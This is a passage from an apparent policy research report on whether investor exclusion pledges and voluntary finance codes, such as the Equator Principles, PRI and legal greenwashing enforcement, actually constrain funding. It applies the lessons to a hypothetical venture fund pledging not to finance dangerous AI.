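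Green and Vallee answer part of this objection well. In a given year, the same coal company borrowed less from banks with strong policies than from banks with weak ones, which a general decline in coal would not explain. Before the policies, exposed companies' borrowing also had not been falling faster than other companies' borrowing. But the drop may have begun in 2014, a year before most banks started to publish policies, and Green and Vallee accept that a policy may appear slightly after a bank starts to withdraw. Some pledges may therefore have announced decisions that banks had already made.

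Oil and gas remained profitable, and banks found them much harder to give up. The Invading Sea (2025), a climate news site, reports that when some European banks sharply cut their fossil fuel lending, other banks and private lenders took over the business. Major banks' lending to oil and gas companies then surged to a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024.

How much a pledge costs to keep therefore seems to matter at least as much as how it is worded. The clearest success came from precisely excluding a declining industry that relied on bank loans. None of these studies tests a precise exclusion of something investors expect to be as profitable as advanced AI.

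### The boycott of South Africa

The campaign against apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, is the classic test of whether selling shares works. American investors sold their shares in companies that did business there. According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, about 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s.

*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examines whether the boycott of South Africa affected share prices. It includes an event study, which compares how a share moved when important news came out with how it would normally have moved that day. The study covered ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). Pressure from legislators and shareholders, and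 companies' decisions to leave the country, had little discernible effect on the value of the companies or on South Africa's financial markets.

One reason is that most of the companies did very little business in South Africa. If a company earned 1% of its profits there, losing all of them should lower its share price by only about 1%, which is hard to detect among ordinary daily movements. The result is therefore weaker evidence about boycotts that target a company's whole business. Teoh and colleagues also suggest that the boycott mainly moved shares from socially responsible investors to more indifferent ones, the substitution Berk and van Binsbergen would expect.

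Supporters of divestment often reply that share prices are the wrong measure, because a campaign works mainly by stigmatizing an activity, which makes a law against it easier to pass. South Africa fits this account, since the divestment campaign came before the law. In October 1986, the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and banned new American investment in the country. Such a ban also binds investors who are indifferent to the cause and would otherwise buy what others sell.

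It is much harder to show that divestment caused the law. Protests in American cities and the violence in South Africa were also pushing Congress to act, and no one can know what it would have done without the share sales. A pledge could also delay a law if it makes an industry look responsible without changing what it does. The net-zero banks' better ESG ratings make this plausible, but no one seems to have tested whether politicians were more lenient toward them as a result.

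## How a pledge can become legally enforceable

An investor can make its pledge enforceable by writing it into a contract. Even without a contract, an investor may face a penalty if it advertises an exclusion to clients and then doesn't apply it. Otherwise, a broken pledge rarely gives anyone a legal claim.

### Why a public promise usually binds nobody

Suppose the venture fund's website says, "We will not fund dangerous AI." The fund then buys its $20 million of shares in the start-up, and a campaigner who read the website wants to sue.

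In English and American law, a promise generally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in exchange, and the campaigner gave nothing. An English investor can bind itself without an exchange by signing a formal document called a deed, but a statement on a website isn't a deed. Courts sometimes enforce a promise because somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but the campaigner lost nothing by believing the website.

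The wording would probably defeat the claim anyway, since a judge would have no standard for deciding whether the start-up's AI is "dangerous". Even signed contracts can have this problem. *Causes of Action*, part of the legal research institute BIICL's work on climate lawsuits, notes that some climate clauses ask only for "best efforts" and that terms such as "net zero" have no standard definition.

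The fund's clients are better placed to sue than the campaigner, because they paid money and may have relied on the promise. But damages normally compensate for financial loss, and the clients may not have lost any money. For example, if the start-up's shares triple in value, the teachers' pension fund will have profited from the broken promise.

Perez and Vandenbergh (2023), in *Making Climate Pledges Stick*, describe a similar gap for companies' climate pledges. European and American disclosure rules push companies to publish their plans, but don't make them keep long-term promises. Someone who accuses a company of greenwashing typically has to show that the company knew when it made the pledge that it could not keep it. That is very hard to prove, and an investor that sincerely pledges in 2026 but changes its mind in 2028 did not lie when it made the pledge.

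In *Climate Pledges, What Now?*, El Daouk and Castro (2023) think contract law is the most plausible way to enforce a pledge in England. They consider liability outside contract uncertain and perhaps unlikely.

Campaigners may find pledges easier to enforce in France. BIICL describes a French lawsuit against BNP Paribas, which had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and two similar groups for investors. The complainants argue that French law lets a court enforce a commitment that one party makes alone, and they want the bank to stop all new fossil fuel financing immediately. If a court accepted that argument, a campaigner could enforce a pledge without having given anything in return.

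### Writing the exclusion into the fund's documents

A venture fund's main contract is its limited partnership agreement, which the general partner and all the limited partners sign. If this agreement forbids certain investments, any limited partner can usually act on a breach. That partner has to prove that the investment falls within the forbidden category, so the wording must be precise.

Limited partners' best remedy is an injunction, a court order that stops the purchase before the fund pays. But they often learn about a deal only from a quarterly report, so the agreement should require the general partner to tell them in advance. After the purchase, they could claim damages if they have lost money. Some agreements also let them remove the general partner or stop contributing to new deals, though removal often requires a large majority or a court's finding of serious misconduct.

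A single limited partner can get special terms in a side letter, a separate agreement with the general partner. A common term is an excuse right, which lets the limited partner stay out of a deal that would break its own investment policy. Using this right usually doesn't reduce the amount the company receives. For example, if the teachers' $50 million is an eighth of a $400 million venture fund, their share of the $20 million investment is $2.5 million. If the teachers' fund uses its excuse right, the other limited partners normally put in the extra $2.5 million, and the start-up still gets $20 million.

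Excuses could stop the deal if enough limited partners used them, because agreements often cap how much extra the others must pay. Investors who want to affect the start-up should therefore ask for an exclusion that covers the whole fund.

Even a signed list of exclusions may not be binding. The Australian company Fiducian hired a manager called Solaris to run part of an ethical fund. Under their agreement, Solaris was to exclude companies that earned more than 10% of their revenue from any of eight activities, including armaments and coal mining. But the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *In the matter of Fiducian Investment Management Services Pty Ltd* (2026) records that the list was only a guideline that Solaris had to consider. The list also left out oil and gas, so Solaris could have followed it and still bought shares in an oil producer.

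### Conditions in investments and loans

An investor can also use its contract with the company. Suppose a bank agrees to lend an AI developer $500 million for a data centre. The bank could protect its interest in safety with several ordinary terms:

- A use-of-proceeds clause says that the developer may spend the loan only on the data centre.
- A covenant is a promise about the developer's conduct during the loan, such as not releasing a model until an outside laboratory has tested it.
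- Staged payments let the bank hand over $100 million now and the rest after it sees the test results.
- Information rights require the developer to report a serious safety failure within, say, five days.
- A default clause lets the bank stop lending and demand early repayment if the developer breaks its promises.

The use-of-proceeds clause is the weakest. As Muñoz and Snyder argue about aerospace loans, money for a harmless project frees the borrower's other money for a harmful one. To show a breach, the bank would only have to prove that the developer spent the loan on something else, but a developer that builds the data centre and then uses it to train a dangerous model has complied with the clause.

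A covenant about testing applies to the dangerous activity itself. To enforce it, the bank only has to show that the developer released the model without the test, not that the model harmed anyone. A demand for early repayment is a serious threat because other lenders' contracts often let them demand their money too, so a bank that wants its loan back may prefer to forgive the breach for a fee.

A smaller penalty is easier to impose. Board Agenda's *Companies fail to credibly commit to net zero pledges* (2022) gives the example of bonds whose interest rate rises if the company misses its emissions target. If the developer had $500 million in such bonds, a rise of a quarter of a percentage point would add $1.25 million a year to its interest. A developer that expected to lose $50 million by delaying its release for a month would rather pay the extra interest.

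A venture fund that buys shares can't demand repayment, but it can pay in instalments, take a board seat or negotiate a veto over particular decisions. It has much less power after the last instalment. Later investors may also insist that the start-up cancel the veto before they invest.

The investor doesn't have to include these terms in future contracts, and nobody outside the contract can normally complain if the investor ignores a breach. In BusinessGreen's *Tackling climate change, clause by clause*, Metz, who promotes climate clauses, calls contract law a "little-used mechanism" for companies' climate goals. Investors could use the same mechanism for dangerous research and AI, but somebody has to want the clause enough to bargain for it.

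### When a broken promise is a misleading statement

Investors that sell funds to the public face a stricter rule against misleading their clients. A regulator can enforce this rule without being a party to any contract. It usually has to prove that the investor's statement misrepresented the fund, and it can obtain a financial penalty even if the clients made money.

Australia has produced the clearest cases. The pension provider Mercer told members that seven "Sustainable Plus" investment options excluded companies involved in alcohol production, gambling and fossil fuels such as thermal coal. But members who chose those options had money in 15 alcohol producers, 19 gambling companies and 15 companies that extracted or sold such fuels. In 2024 the Federal Court ordered Mercer to pay A$11.3 million, according to the financial regulator, ASIC (2024).

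Vanguard sold an "ethically conscious" bond fund worth over A$1 billion, but nobody had screened about 74% of the fund's securities by value against the ethical criteria. The penalty for this failure was A$12.9 million (ASIC, 2024). ASIC had asked for A$21.6 million, and the court gave a 25% discount for cooperation, according to Ashurst's *Federal Court approves ASIC's second civil penalty of $12.9 million*. The penalty covers only what Vanguard admitted. ASIC lost the main point that Vanguard contested, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Largest greenwashing penalty so far of $12.9m imposed on Vanguard* explains.

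The pension fund Active Super lost a court case over its claims to exclude certain investments. It had told members that Russian investments were "out" after the invasion of Ukraine, but it held shares in companies including Gazprom. It also had money in casinos and coal mining, which it claimed to have eliminated. ASIC's *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025) quotes the judge's complaint that the fund ran "a host of contrived arguments in its defence". Gilbert + Tobin's *ESG representations and compliance* (2026) reports that Active Super also listed nuclear weapons among its exclusions, though the breaches that the court found concerned other industries. An investor that falsely advertised a nuclear weapons exclusion could presumably face a similar case.

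In August 2026 a court ordered Fiducian, the company that had hired Solaris, to pay A$7.3 million in penalties over a much smaller fund. That was almost half of the A$15.57 million the fund held for its 158 investors when it closed in 2024. Fiducian had promised to avoid companies that polluted unnecessarily and to monitor the managers it hired. Financial advisers repeatedly warned that the fund held large mining companies. When an employee suggested excluding fossil fuels, Fiducian's executive chair replied that ethical investing was "still a fad". Fiducian admitted the breaches and agreed with ASIC on the amount of the penalties before the court made its order.

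The Supreme Court of New South Wales ordered Fiducian to pay A$2.3 million for misleading statements and A$5 million for failing to run the fund with reasonable care. ASIC's *Court orders Fiducian Investment Management Services to pay $7.3 million penalty* (2026) calls the A$5 million the first greenwashing penalty for breach of that duty. There was no evidence that clients had directly lost money, and the fund had returned 7.62% a year. ASIC also did not have to prove that Fiducian meant to deceive anyone. It was enough that Fiducian had no reasonable grounds for its promises, because it never compared the fund's holdings with them. A lack of reasonable grounds is much easier to prove than the knowledge that Perez and Vandenbergh describe.

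Regulators can also punish a broken process pledge. DWS, Deutsche Bank's fund management subsidiary, claimed that environmental and social concerns were part of its "DNA". The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that from 2018 to 2021 DWS had failed to follow parts of its own policy for considering them. DWS agreed to pay $25 million, of which $19 million was for these statements and the rest was for poor controls against money laundering (SEC, *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations*, 2023). It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

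German prosecutors then fined DWS €25 million (IPE, 2025). The two penalties concern the same behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27 Million in German Greenwashing Case* (2025). DWS (2025) accepted the German fine and admitted that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant". Its chief executive had already resigned after police raided its offices in 2022.

The example venture fund faces less legal risk because its clients are a few large institutions and its promise is vague. If it had told them that an expert assessed every AI investment, and no expert had, a regulator or client could try to prove that this specific claim was false.

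A successful case still doesn't take money away from the dangerous company. Fiducian had to pay the government, cover ASIC's costs and write to the fund's former investors. Enforcement also depends on the regulator's priorities. The SEC, the American financial regulator, fined the fund manager WisdomTree $4 million in October 2024. WisdomTree's funds had invested in coal, gas and tobacco companies after promising to avoid fossil fuels and tobacco, according to NYU's Securities Enforcement Empirical Database. But about a month before the fine, the SEC had disbanded its team for such cases, ESG Dive reported. Hall & Wilcox's *ASIC greenwashing penalty* notes that greenwashing was not a specific enforcement priority in Australia for 2026, although ASIC pursued Fiducian anyway.

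### Suing a bank that promised nothing

A court could also limit what an investor funds because the funding harms others, even if the investor has made no pledge. The environmental group Milieudefensie is seeking such a ruling against the Dutch bank ING. It began the case in March 2025 with hundreds of co-plaintiffs and nearly 10,000 pages of evidence, according to Milieudefensie's *All legal documents of our Climate Case against ING*.

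Milieudefensie wants ING to stop financing oil and gas companies that are developing new projects, and to cut the emissions it finances in line with international climate pathways. It has to persuade the court that ING owes a duty of care under Dutch law and that the bank's lending breaches that duty. If it wins, it could get a court order that changes ING's lending, which none of the greenwashing penalties did.

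On 9 September 2026 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that all of the claims against ING could proceed. Milieudefensie (2026) called this an important first victory and expected hearings in spring 2027. The court has not yet decided whether ING did anything wrong.

ING's main defence, set out in its *Climate case*, is that if it drops high-emitting customers, another bank will finance them and emissions will probably stay the same. ING also argues that Dutch and European lawmakers chose not to make banks withdraw from high-emitting industries. The first argument is stronger for oil and gas than for coal, since Green and Vallee found that coal companies borrowed less after banks such as ING withdrew.

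A similar case against Shell may decide how far Dutch courts can go. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court cancelled the order in 2024, although it accepted that Shell had some duty to limit emissions. At the Supreme Court hearing on 22 May 2026, Shell argued that lawmakers should set such limits, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Chambers and Partners expect a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027 (*Climate Change Regulation 2026*, 2026). They also report that Germany's highest civil court refused in May 2026 to set emissions limits in cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz.

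A case against an AI investor would be harder to prove than a climate case. Climate campaigners can cite calculations of how fast emissions have to fall, but there is no agreed figure for how much AI development is too much. Plaintiffs suing an AI investor would also have to connect that investor's money with a disaster that hasn't happened. A precise pledge might help them a little, as evidence that investors themselves considered the activity too dangerous to fund.

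### Turning "no dangerous AI" into a fund term

A contract is therefore the most promising route for the venture fund. Suppose the teachers' pension fund refuses to commit its $50 million until the partnership agreement replaces "we will not fund dangerous AI" with the following terms:

| Part | Term | What it prevents | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined activity | The fund will not pay money to any company that has a model able to guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus | The partners can't decide that "dangerous" describes other companies | The model could be dangerous in another way, such as by attacking power grids |
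| Trigger | Before every payment, the fund must hold a certificate, less than 90 days old, that the company has no such model | The partners can't invest first and ask questions later | The company could build the model after the last payment |
| Outside assessor | The limited partners choose the laboratory that tests the models, and the general partner can't dismiss it | The partners can't rely on the start-up's own account | The laboratory could miss the danger, or the start-up could hide its best model |
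| Remedy | The general partner gives its fees and profits from a forbidden deal to a named charity; the charity or any limited partner may ask a court to stop the payment | The general partner can't profit directly from a breach | The start-up keeps any money that it has already received |
| Amendment rule | A change needs the charity's consent, the consent of limited partners with 90% of the capital, and six months' public notice | The partners can't drop the rule when an attractive deal appears | The firm could raise another fund without the rule |

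The definition needs a test that two laboratories would carry out in the same way. For example, untrained volunteers could try to plan the production of a harmless virus, half using the model and half using only a search engine. The company would fail if the group using the model did better by more than a stated margin. The laboratory should test the model without its safety filters, because anyone who stole it could remove them.

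A definition based on computing power would be simpler, but developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it. The test for help with viruses covers only one danger. The agreement could cover others, such as a model breaking into a power company's network, but each needs its own test, which slows the assessment.

With the trigger, if the fund has no certificate when the start-up's offer closes on Friday, it can't pay, however promising the start-up looks. The test may take a month, and the founders may take another fund's $20 million instead. The venture fund will then have kept its promise but lost the deal, and the start-up will build the same model anyway. If the fund does invest, its contract with the start-up could require new tests for each major model. If the start-up failed one, the fund could withhold the next instalment, but it couldn't recover the earlier ones.

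The assessor may also make mistakes. WisdomTree used outside data suppliers that missed some fossil fuel and tobacco companies, according to ESG Today's *SEC Fines WisdomTree $4 Million for Investing in Fossil Fuels and Tobacco*. A company's tobacco sales are much easier to check than an AI model's abilities. The agreement should therefore give the assessor direct access to the model and the right to say publicly if access is refused. The assessor's fee should also be the same whatever it finds.

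The remedy has to work even when the forbidden investment succeeds. Suppose the fund buys the shares anyway and they triple in value to $60 million. The general partner would normally take a fifth of the $40 million profit, or $8 million, and the limited partners would get the other $32 million. Under the new term, the $8 million goes to the charity. The limited partners still get their $32 million and have little reason to complain, so the charity needs its own right to sue. English law has allowed this since 1999 if the contract clearly gives the outsider that right. The charity should also receive every certificate, or it may never learn of a breach.

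A contract can set the payment for a breach in advance, and El Daouk and Castro suggest a "climate remediation fee" for building contracts. But an English court won't enforce a payment that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The $8 million is easier to defend than a $1 billion penalty, because it only takes away what the general partner gained.

The general partner might also refuse to pay, or have no money left. Perez and Vandenbergh propose a solution to this problem for climate pledges. A company would arrange an irrevocable letter of credit, under which a bank commits to buying carbon credits if the company misses its emissions target. The company would have to give the bank security. The Regulatory Review's *Private Enforcement of Corporate Climate Pledges* (2023) explains that a third party could then hold the company to its goal.

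The venture fund could adapt this by having a bank promise $5 million to the charity if the laboratory certifies a breach. The bank's expected cost would be $100,000 if it thinks the chance of a breach is 2%, and $2 million if it thinks the chance is 40%. A sincere investor would therefore pay much less for the guarantee than one that expects to break its word, provided the bank can tell them apart. Perez and Vandenbergh call this a costly signal, and it would help clients identify investors who mean what they promise. The comparison with climate is imperfect because a bank can buy carbon credits to make up for missing emissions cuts, but can't buy anything that makes a dangerous model safe again.

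The amendment rule protects better against the general partner acting alone than against everyone changing their minds together. Requiring the charity's consent helps in the second case, because the charity gains nothing from the forbidden investment. Still, the partners could set up a new fund or create a separate company to buy the shares. The agreement should therefore cover every fund the firm manages, though it can't cover a partner who leaves and starts another firm.

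### Waivers, damages and silence

Most investors' contracts would be easier to change than this one, because two parties can normally amend a contract whenever they both agree, and one can waive a breach by the other. If a bank has a safety covenant with an AI developer that is about to make a great deal of money, both may prefer to drop the covenant. The people whom a disaster would harm have no say unless the contract gives somebody like the charity a right to object.

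Damages are also a poor remedy for a catastrophe. Suppose the start-up's model helps someone cause a pandemic that kills ten million people, and a court somehow makes the $400 million venture fund pay everything it has, which comes to $40 for each death. The fund can't lose more than it owns, so even if it were certain to be sued, it would not take the full harm into account. If the pandemic killed everyone, there would be no lawsuit. The useful remedies stop a payment or delay a release before the harm occurs.

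Enforcement may also lead investors to promise less. Fiducian, for example, could have met its duty of care by changing what the fund held, but it could also have kept the oil shares and rewritten the fund's aims or documents to match, so that clients knew what they were buying. An investor that had never claimed to be ethical could have held the same shares without penalty. The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Unit Hit with SEC Penalties Over ESG Claims* (2023) similarly notes that companies that try to be active on ESG issues can attract legal claims.

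If an investor were liable for every mistake, even when it had been careful, its lawyers would reasonably tell it to write "we aim to avoid" or to say nothing. Investors would be most likely to drop precise exclusions and keep vague pledges, because breaches of precise exclusions are easier to prove in court.

In the cases described here, regulators have not punished that kind of honest mistake. Vanguard had left most of its fund unscreened, Fiducian never compared its holdings with its promises, and the judges in the Mercer and Active Super cases blamed a lack of proper systems. An investor that checks its holdings, corrects errors quickly and tells clients about the gaps is much less likely to be punished.

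If an investor doesn't know whether it owns the companies it claims to exclude, its clients are better off without the claim. It is more worrying when a careful investor deletes a precise promise because it sees a small legal risk in keeping it and no reward. Large clients can provide that reward by making the promise a condition of investing their money, as the teachers' fund did with its $50 million.

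## How voluntary codes in finance are monitored

If no contract backs a pledge, the other investors who signed it are usually best placed to check that it is kept. The Equator Principles, a code for banks that finance large construction projects, offer more than 20 years of evidence on how well this works. Ten institutions launched the code in 2003, and 126 belonged to it in June 2026. It sets out in detail how banks should check their borrowers, but contains much less about who should monitor the banks' own compliance.

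### A loan under the Equator Principles

Banks wrote the code after campaigners criticised them for financing destructive dams and pipelines, as Weber and Acheta (2016) recount in *The Equator Principles*, a study for the UN Environment Programme and a Canadian think tank. The code mainly covers project finance, in which the project's earnings, such as a new power station's electricity sales, repay almost all of the loan. If protesters or a court stop the project, the bank may lose its money, so it has a commercial reason to look for trouble in advance.

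The current text of the Equator Principles (2020), known as EP4, applies to project finance for anything that costs $10 million or more, and to some company loans of at least $50 million. Suppose an AI developer asks a signatory for $500 million to build a data centre. The loan would go through these steps:

1. The bank chooses a risk category. Category A is for potentially significant harm that is "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented", B is for limited and mostly reversible harm, and C is for little or none.
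2. The developer assesses the environmental and social risks. If the data centre drew 50 megawatts around the clock from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would cause about 175,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Above 100,000 tonnes, the developer must also examine cleaner alternatives.
3. The bank compares the project with a standard. In 35 high-income countries this is local law. Elsewhere it is the standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to companies.
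4. If the project falls short, the bank and the developer agree on an action plan to close the gaps.
5. The developer consults the people whom the project affects and gives them a way to complain.
6. An independent consultant reviews the work. This is compulsory in category A, but the bank has some discretion in category B.
7. In the loan agreement, the developer promises to follow the plans and report at least once a year. If it breaks this covenant and does not put things right within an agreed period, the bank may declare a default.
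8. Outside experts monitor the project, or verify the developer's own monitoring, for as long as the loan lasts.
9. The bank publishes yearly totals of its loans by risk category, industry and region. It also names the projects it has financed, but only if the clients consent.

Signatories promise to refuse loans to projects that don't comply. But a project complies by going through the steps and meeting the standards, and the bank doesn't have to refuse a compliant project however much overall harm it would do. Weber and Acheta pointed out that under the previous version of the code, a coal power station could emit far more than 100,000 tonnes a year and still comply by disclosing its emissions. The bank also makes most of the judgements itself, including whether a departure from the standards is justified.

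The code defines the communities affected by a project as local ones, so the review would cover the data centre's water use and noise, but probably not whether a model trained there could help somebody make a virus.

### What can happen to a bank

The Equator Principles Association's *Governance Rules* (2022) required banks that signed to take "all appropriate steps" to comply, but a bank could lose its membership only for not reporting or not paying the annual fee. A bank that missed its reporting deadline got a reminder after one month and a final warning, copied to its chief executive, after two. After four months the association removed it without further notice.

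Under these rules, a bank that skipped the review of a destructive mine but sent in its figures on time would remain a member, while one that reviewed every project thoroughly but forgot to report would be removed. BankTrack, a Dutch-based group that campaigns about banks' lending, complained about this when the association introduced the removal procedure.

The association also lacked "the authority or the capacity" to answer concerns about particular projects. Members gave up the right to sue each other over their conduct as members, except for fraud, and under its disclaimer the code gives no one legal rights.

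The members of the Equator Principles dissolved their association in 2024, but a central office still runs the code, with stricter entry requirements. According to Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory to the EPs*, a new signatory spends about 18 months on probation and must undergo an independent review before it becomes a full member. According to the Equator Principles website, full members need another review at least every three years, based on a sample of their deals, and must publish a summary. A reviewer who reads the loan files could catch a bank that left out a mine, if the sample includes that deal. The office does not verify the banks' figures or how they apply the code, according to Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*.

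People near a project still have nowhere to complain about a bank under the Equator Principles. In 2019 the association behind the code said it would consider a complaints system for the whole code, but its chair later ruled this out, according to BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026). In December 2025 campaigners nevertheless submitted what they called the first formal complaint, against MUFG and other possible lenders to a gas project in Papua New Guinea. Six months later they reported that the association had failed to consider it, and that a fifth of the signatories had refused to finance the project, a decision the code leaves to each bank.

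The signatories could not easily have agreed to refuse finance together, because the Equator Principles, to stay within competition law, forbid members to propose or contemplate a "collective boycott of any Client, Sector or Project". Under the Principles, each bank should also assume that any project can comply, given enough time and willingness. That assumption suits a code for improving dams and mines, but an exclusion pledge assumes that some activities should not go ahead, however willing the company is to improve them.

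### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois and passes under the Missouri River near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. In 2016 it drew large protests from people who feared a leak would poison the tribe's water. Banks that had signed the Equator Principles still financed it.

The code did little to stop the banks, because it accepts the laws of certain countries, including the United States, as sufficient. The banks could rely on American permits and did not have to apply the IFC's standard on Indigenous peoples. Greep (2020) of BankTrack argues in *In 2020, the Equator Principles struggle to remain relevant* that the pipeline showed this trust in rich countries' laws to be unfounded.

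The scandal did change the code. BankTrack and its allies launched a campaign in 2017, ten banks wrote to the association about how the code treated rich countries, and the members agreed to revise it. EP4 keeps the exemption but requires banks to consider whether any IFC standard would be useful as guidance. In every country, an independent consultant must now evaluate how the client consulted Indigenous peoples when a project would, for example, move them off their traditional land. If it remains unclear whether they consented, the bank decides whether that is a justified deviation, so it can still lend.

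The new text did not come into force until 2020, even though the pipeline's opponents could see the route on a map and march to it. The association could not punish the lenders under its removal rules, which covered only reports and fees.

### What outsiders can see

BankTrack has done much of the checking that the association did not do. In 2020 it looked for public evidence of steps required by the code at 37 projects in high-risk industries such as oil, mining and hydropower. For 24 of them, evidence of a consultation process, a complaints procedure or both was missing, and for 16 of those 24 it found evidence of neither.

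Missing evidence doesn't prove that the banks skipped the steps. According to Greep, BankTrack showed its results to the banks, and a few pointed to documents it had missed. Others insisted that the procedures existed but could not show them, in some cases because of client confidentiality. BankTrack then studied nine projects more closely and found that some local people had never heard of the complaints procedure, while others did not trust the company enough to use it. The projects were hand-picked and BankTrack is a campaigning group, so the results can't be applied to all Equator loans, but they show that a bank can report a project as compliant when the people living beside it have noticed no protection.

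Such checks are harder because clients can keep a project's name secret. In 2020, almost half of the banks had not named all their projects, and 11 had named none. The association also used to delete project names from its website after two years. This ended after BankTrack built its own database and the association followed with another in 2021. In 2026, BankTrack still called the naming of projects "patchy".

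Weber and Acheta had earlier found similar gaps. They compared the reports of all 80 members in 2014 with seven of the code's reporting requirements. Only 44% of members reported every year, although 92% gave the number of deals they had screened. Only two members disclosed everything required. Larger banks and longer-standing members reported more fully, perhaps because campaigners watch big banks more closely.

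### Who signs

Banks that sign the code differ from other banks in ways the code did not cause. In *Banking on the equator*, Scholtens and Dam (2007) found that early signatories were significantly larger than other banks and had different social and environmental policies, and that shareholders did not react badly to the announcements. They conclude that banks used the code to signal responsible conduct, and they estimate that signing and reviewing projects cost a tiny fraction of the fees a bank earned.

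Pressure from other banks also matters. Several banks usually share a project loan, and a signatory whose partners haven't signed may have to do the environmental review for all of them. A signatory that arranged half of its project loans over the past five years with one particular bank has a strong reason to persuade that bank to sign and share the work, but it has little reason to do so if they arranged only one loan in 50 together.

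Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019), in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, used this difference to measure peer pressure across 18,729 collaborations between 2003 and 2014. Banks under the strongest pressure were 33% more likely to sign than those under the weakest. Public campaigns also persuaded banks to sign, but had little effect on very large ones. Banks that often work together may resemble each other in other ways, so shared interests could explain some of the 33%. The study measured only whether banks signed, and Contreras and colleagues knew of no study showing how far the code had advanced sustainable development.

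### What changed after banks signed

Weber and Acheta interviewed people at six member banks and one campaign group. All the banks had ways to use the environmental review in lending decisions, but none of their representatives said that signing had changed how they assessed projects. The code seemed to describe what good project lenders were already doing. The sample is small, though, and bankers may be inclined to say that they had always been careful.

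Studies of loan prices find more change. *Does it pay to be Green?* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) finds that companies that borrowed from signatories to fund projects paid lower interest margins and attracted more lenders. Power and Tandja-M. suggest that a company shows it is serious about its environmental commitments by choosing a demanding bank. They also estimate that other companies would not get cheaper loans if a new policy pushed them towards these banks, so the discount seems to depend on borrowers choosing the scrutiny themselves.

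The most detailed evidence comes from *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues. They studied 17,643 American company loans from 2001 to 2007, when Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase signed the code one after another. They compared how each bank's loans changed after it signed with similar loans from banks that had not yet signed or never did. The code did not formally apply to ordinary company loans at the time, so any effect had to spread from the banks' project finance teams to the rest of their lending.

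Interest margins fell by about 0.45 percentage points relative to the comparison loans. On an average loan of $302 million, that would save the borrower nearly $1.4 million a year. When Amiram and colleagues compared loans to the same borrower, the fall was about 0.20 points and the statistical evidence was weaker. More than half of the first estimate may therefore be due to which companies borrowed from these banks.

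Contracts were also available for 1,340 of the loans. After signing the code, a bank was about 19 percentage points more likely to include an environmental covenant and 14 points more likely to demand an outside audit or consultant. Bank of America's earlier contract with NCI Building Systems, for example, had only limited environmental terms, but a later one required the company to disclose problems and act on them.

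At banks that had signed, loans with these covenants were more likely to end early or be renegotiated. Amiram and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks enforced the covenants. But they did not observe the reason for each change, and a borrower may end a loan early because it found a cheaper one. Borrowers' scores for reducing emissions also rose by about eight points out of 100. The scores partly reward commitments, so the rise is weaker evidence than a measured fall in pollution.

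These results are compatible with Weber and Acheta's interviews. Project lenders may have had little to learn from a code that described methods they already used, while their colleagues in ordinary lending had more to learn. However, Amiram and colleagues studied only four banks, all of which left the code in 2024. Researchers could now test whether the covenants disappeared too.

### Why membership fell

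The code had 138 members in 38 countries at the end of 2022, according to the Equator Principles Association's *Activity Report 2022*. The later fall to 126 was modest in number, but it included the four American banks, among them Citi, which had drafted the original text. *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* (Saldinger, 2024) reports that they left after changes to the code's governance and signatory rules, while Republican politicians were pressing American financial institutions over environmental and social policies. It is hard to tell whether the rule changes or the political pressure mattered more.

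The Nordic bank Nordea gave a different reason when it left the Equator Principles in April 2026. Nordea, a member since 2007, said it no longer needed the code because its own lending process now included environmental and social risks. It also did little business that the code covered. Nordea's *Equator Principles Reporting 2025* lists one project finance deal for the year. Nordea may well keep its standards, but its clients and critics will no longer get the yearly report or the outside review that came with membership.

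Other banks have continued to join. Commerzbank and the Turkish bank Garanti BBVA signed in 2025, according to Equator Principles (2025) announcements.

### Two codes with someone at the door

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which investors launched with UN support in 2006, have far more signatories and require less of them. Signatories promise to consider ESG issues when they invest and to report on how they do it. Since 2018 they have also had to meet minimum requirements: a responsible investment policy that covers more than half of their assets, staff to carry it out, and oversight by senior managers. An investor that falls short has two years to improve.

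In 2020 the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) removed five of its roughly 3,000 signatories for not meeting its requirements. Others may have improved or resigned to avoid removal, so the threat may have had more effect than that number suggests. But the requirements are easy to meet. A fund could satisfy all of them while owning shares in every listed maker of nuclear weapons. Kim and Yoon found that signing brought actively managed American funds more money from clients but did not improve their ESG scores.

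The Financial Reporting Council, a regulator, oversees the UK Stewardship Code, which covers how investors look after clients' money and use their influence over companies. Investors apply to join by sending the regulator a report on what they have done, and it decides whether the report is good enough. For its first list under the 2020 version of the code, it accepted 125 of 189 applicants. Separate financial rules require British fund managers with professional clients to disclose whether they follow the code or what they do instead.

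The regulator does not depend on applicants to exist, and it turned away a third of them, which is a serious check. But it judges applicants on their reports, so an investor that clearly and honestly describes its talks with an arms company could pass even if the talks achieved nothing.

| Code | What signatories promise | Who checks | Possible sanction | Sanctions used | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
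| Equator Principles | To take large projects through set steps and refuse those that don't comply | The banks, with an outside review at least every three years | Removal; under the 2022 rules, only for missing reports or fees | No known removal over a project | No change reported in interviews; cheaper loans and more covenants in loan data |
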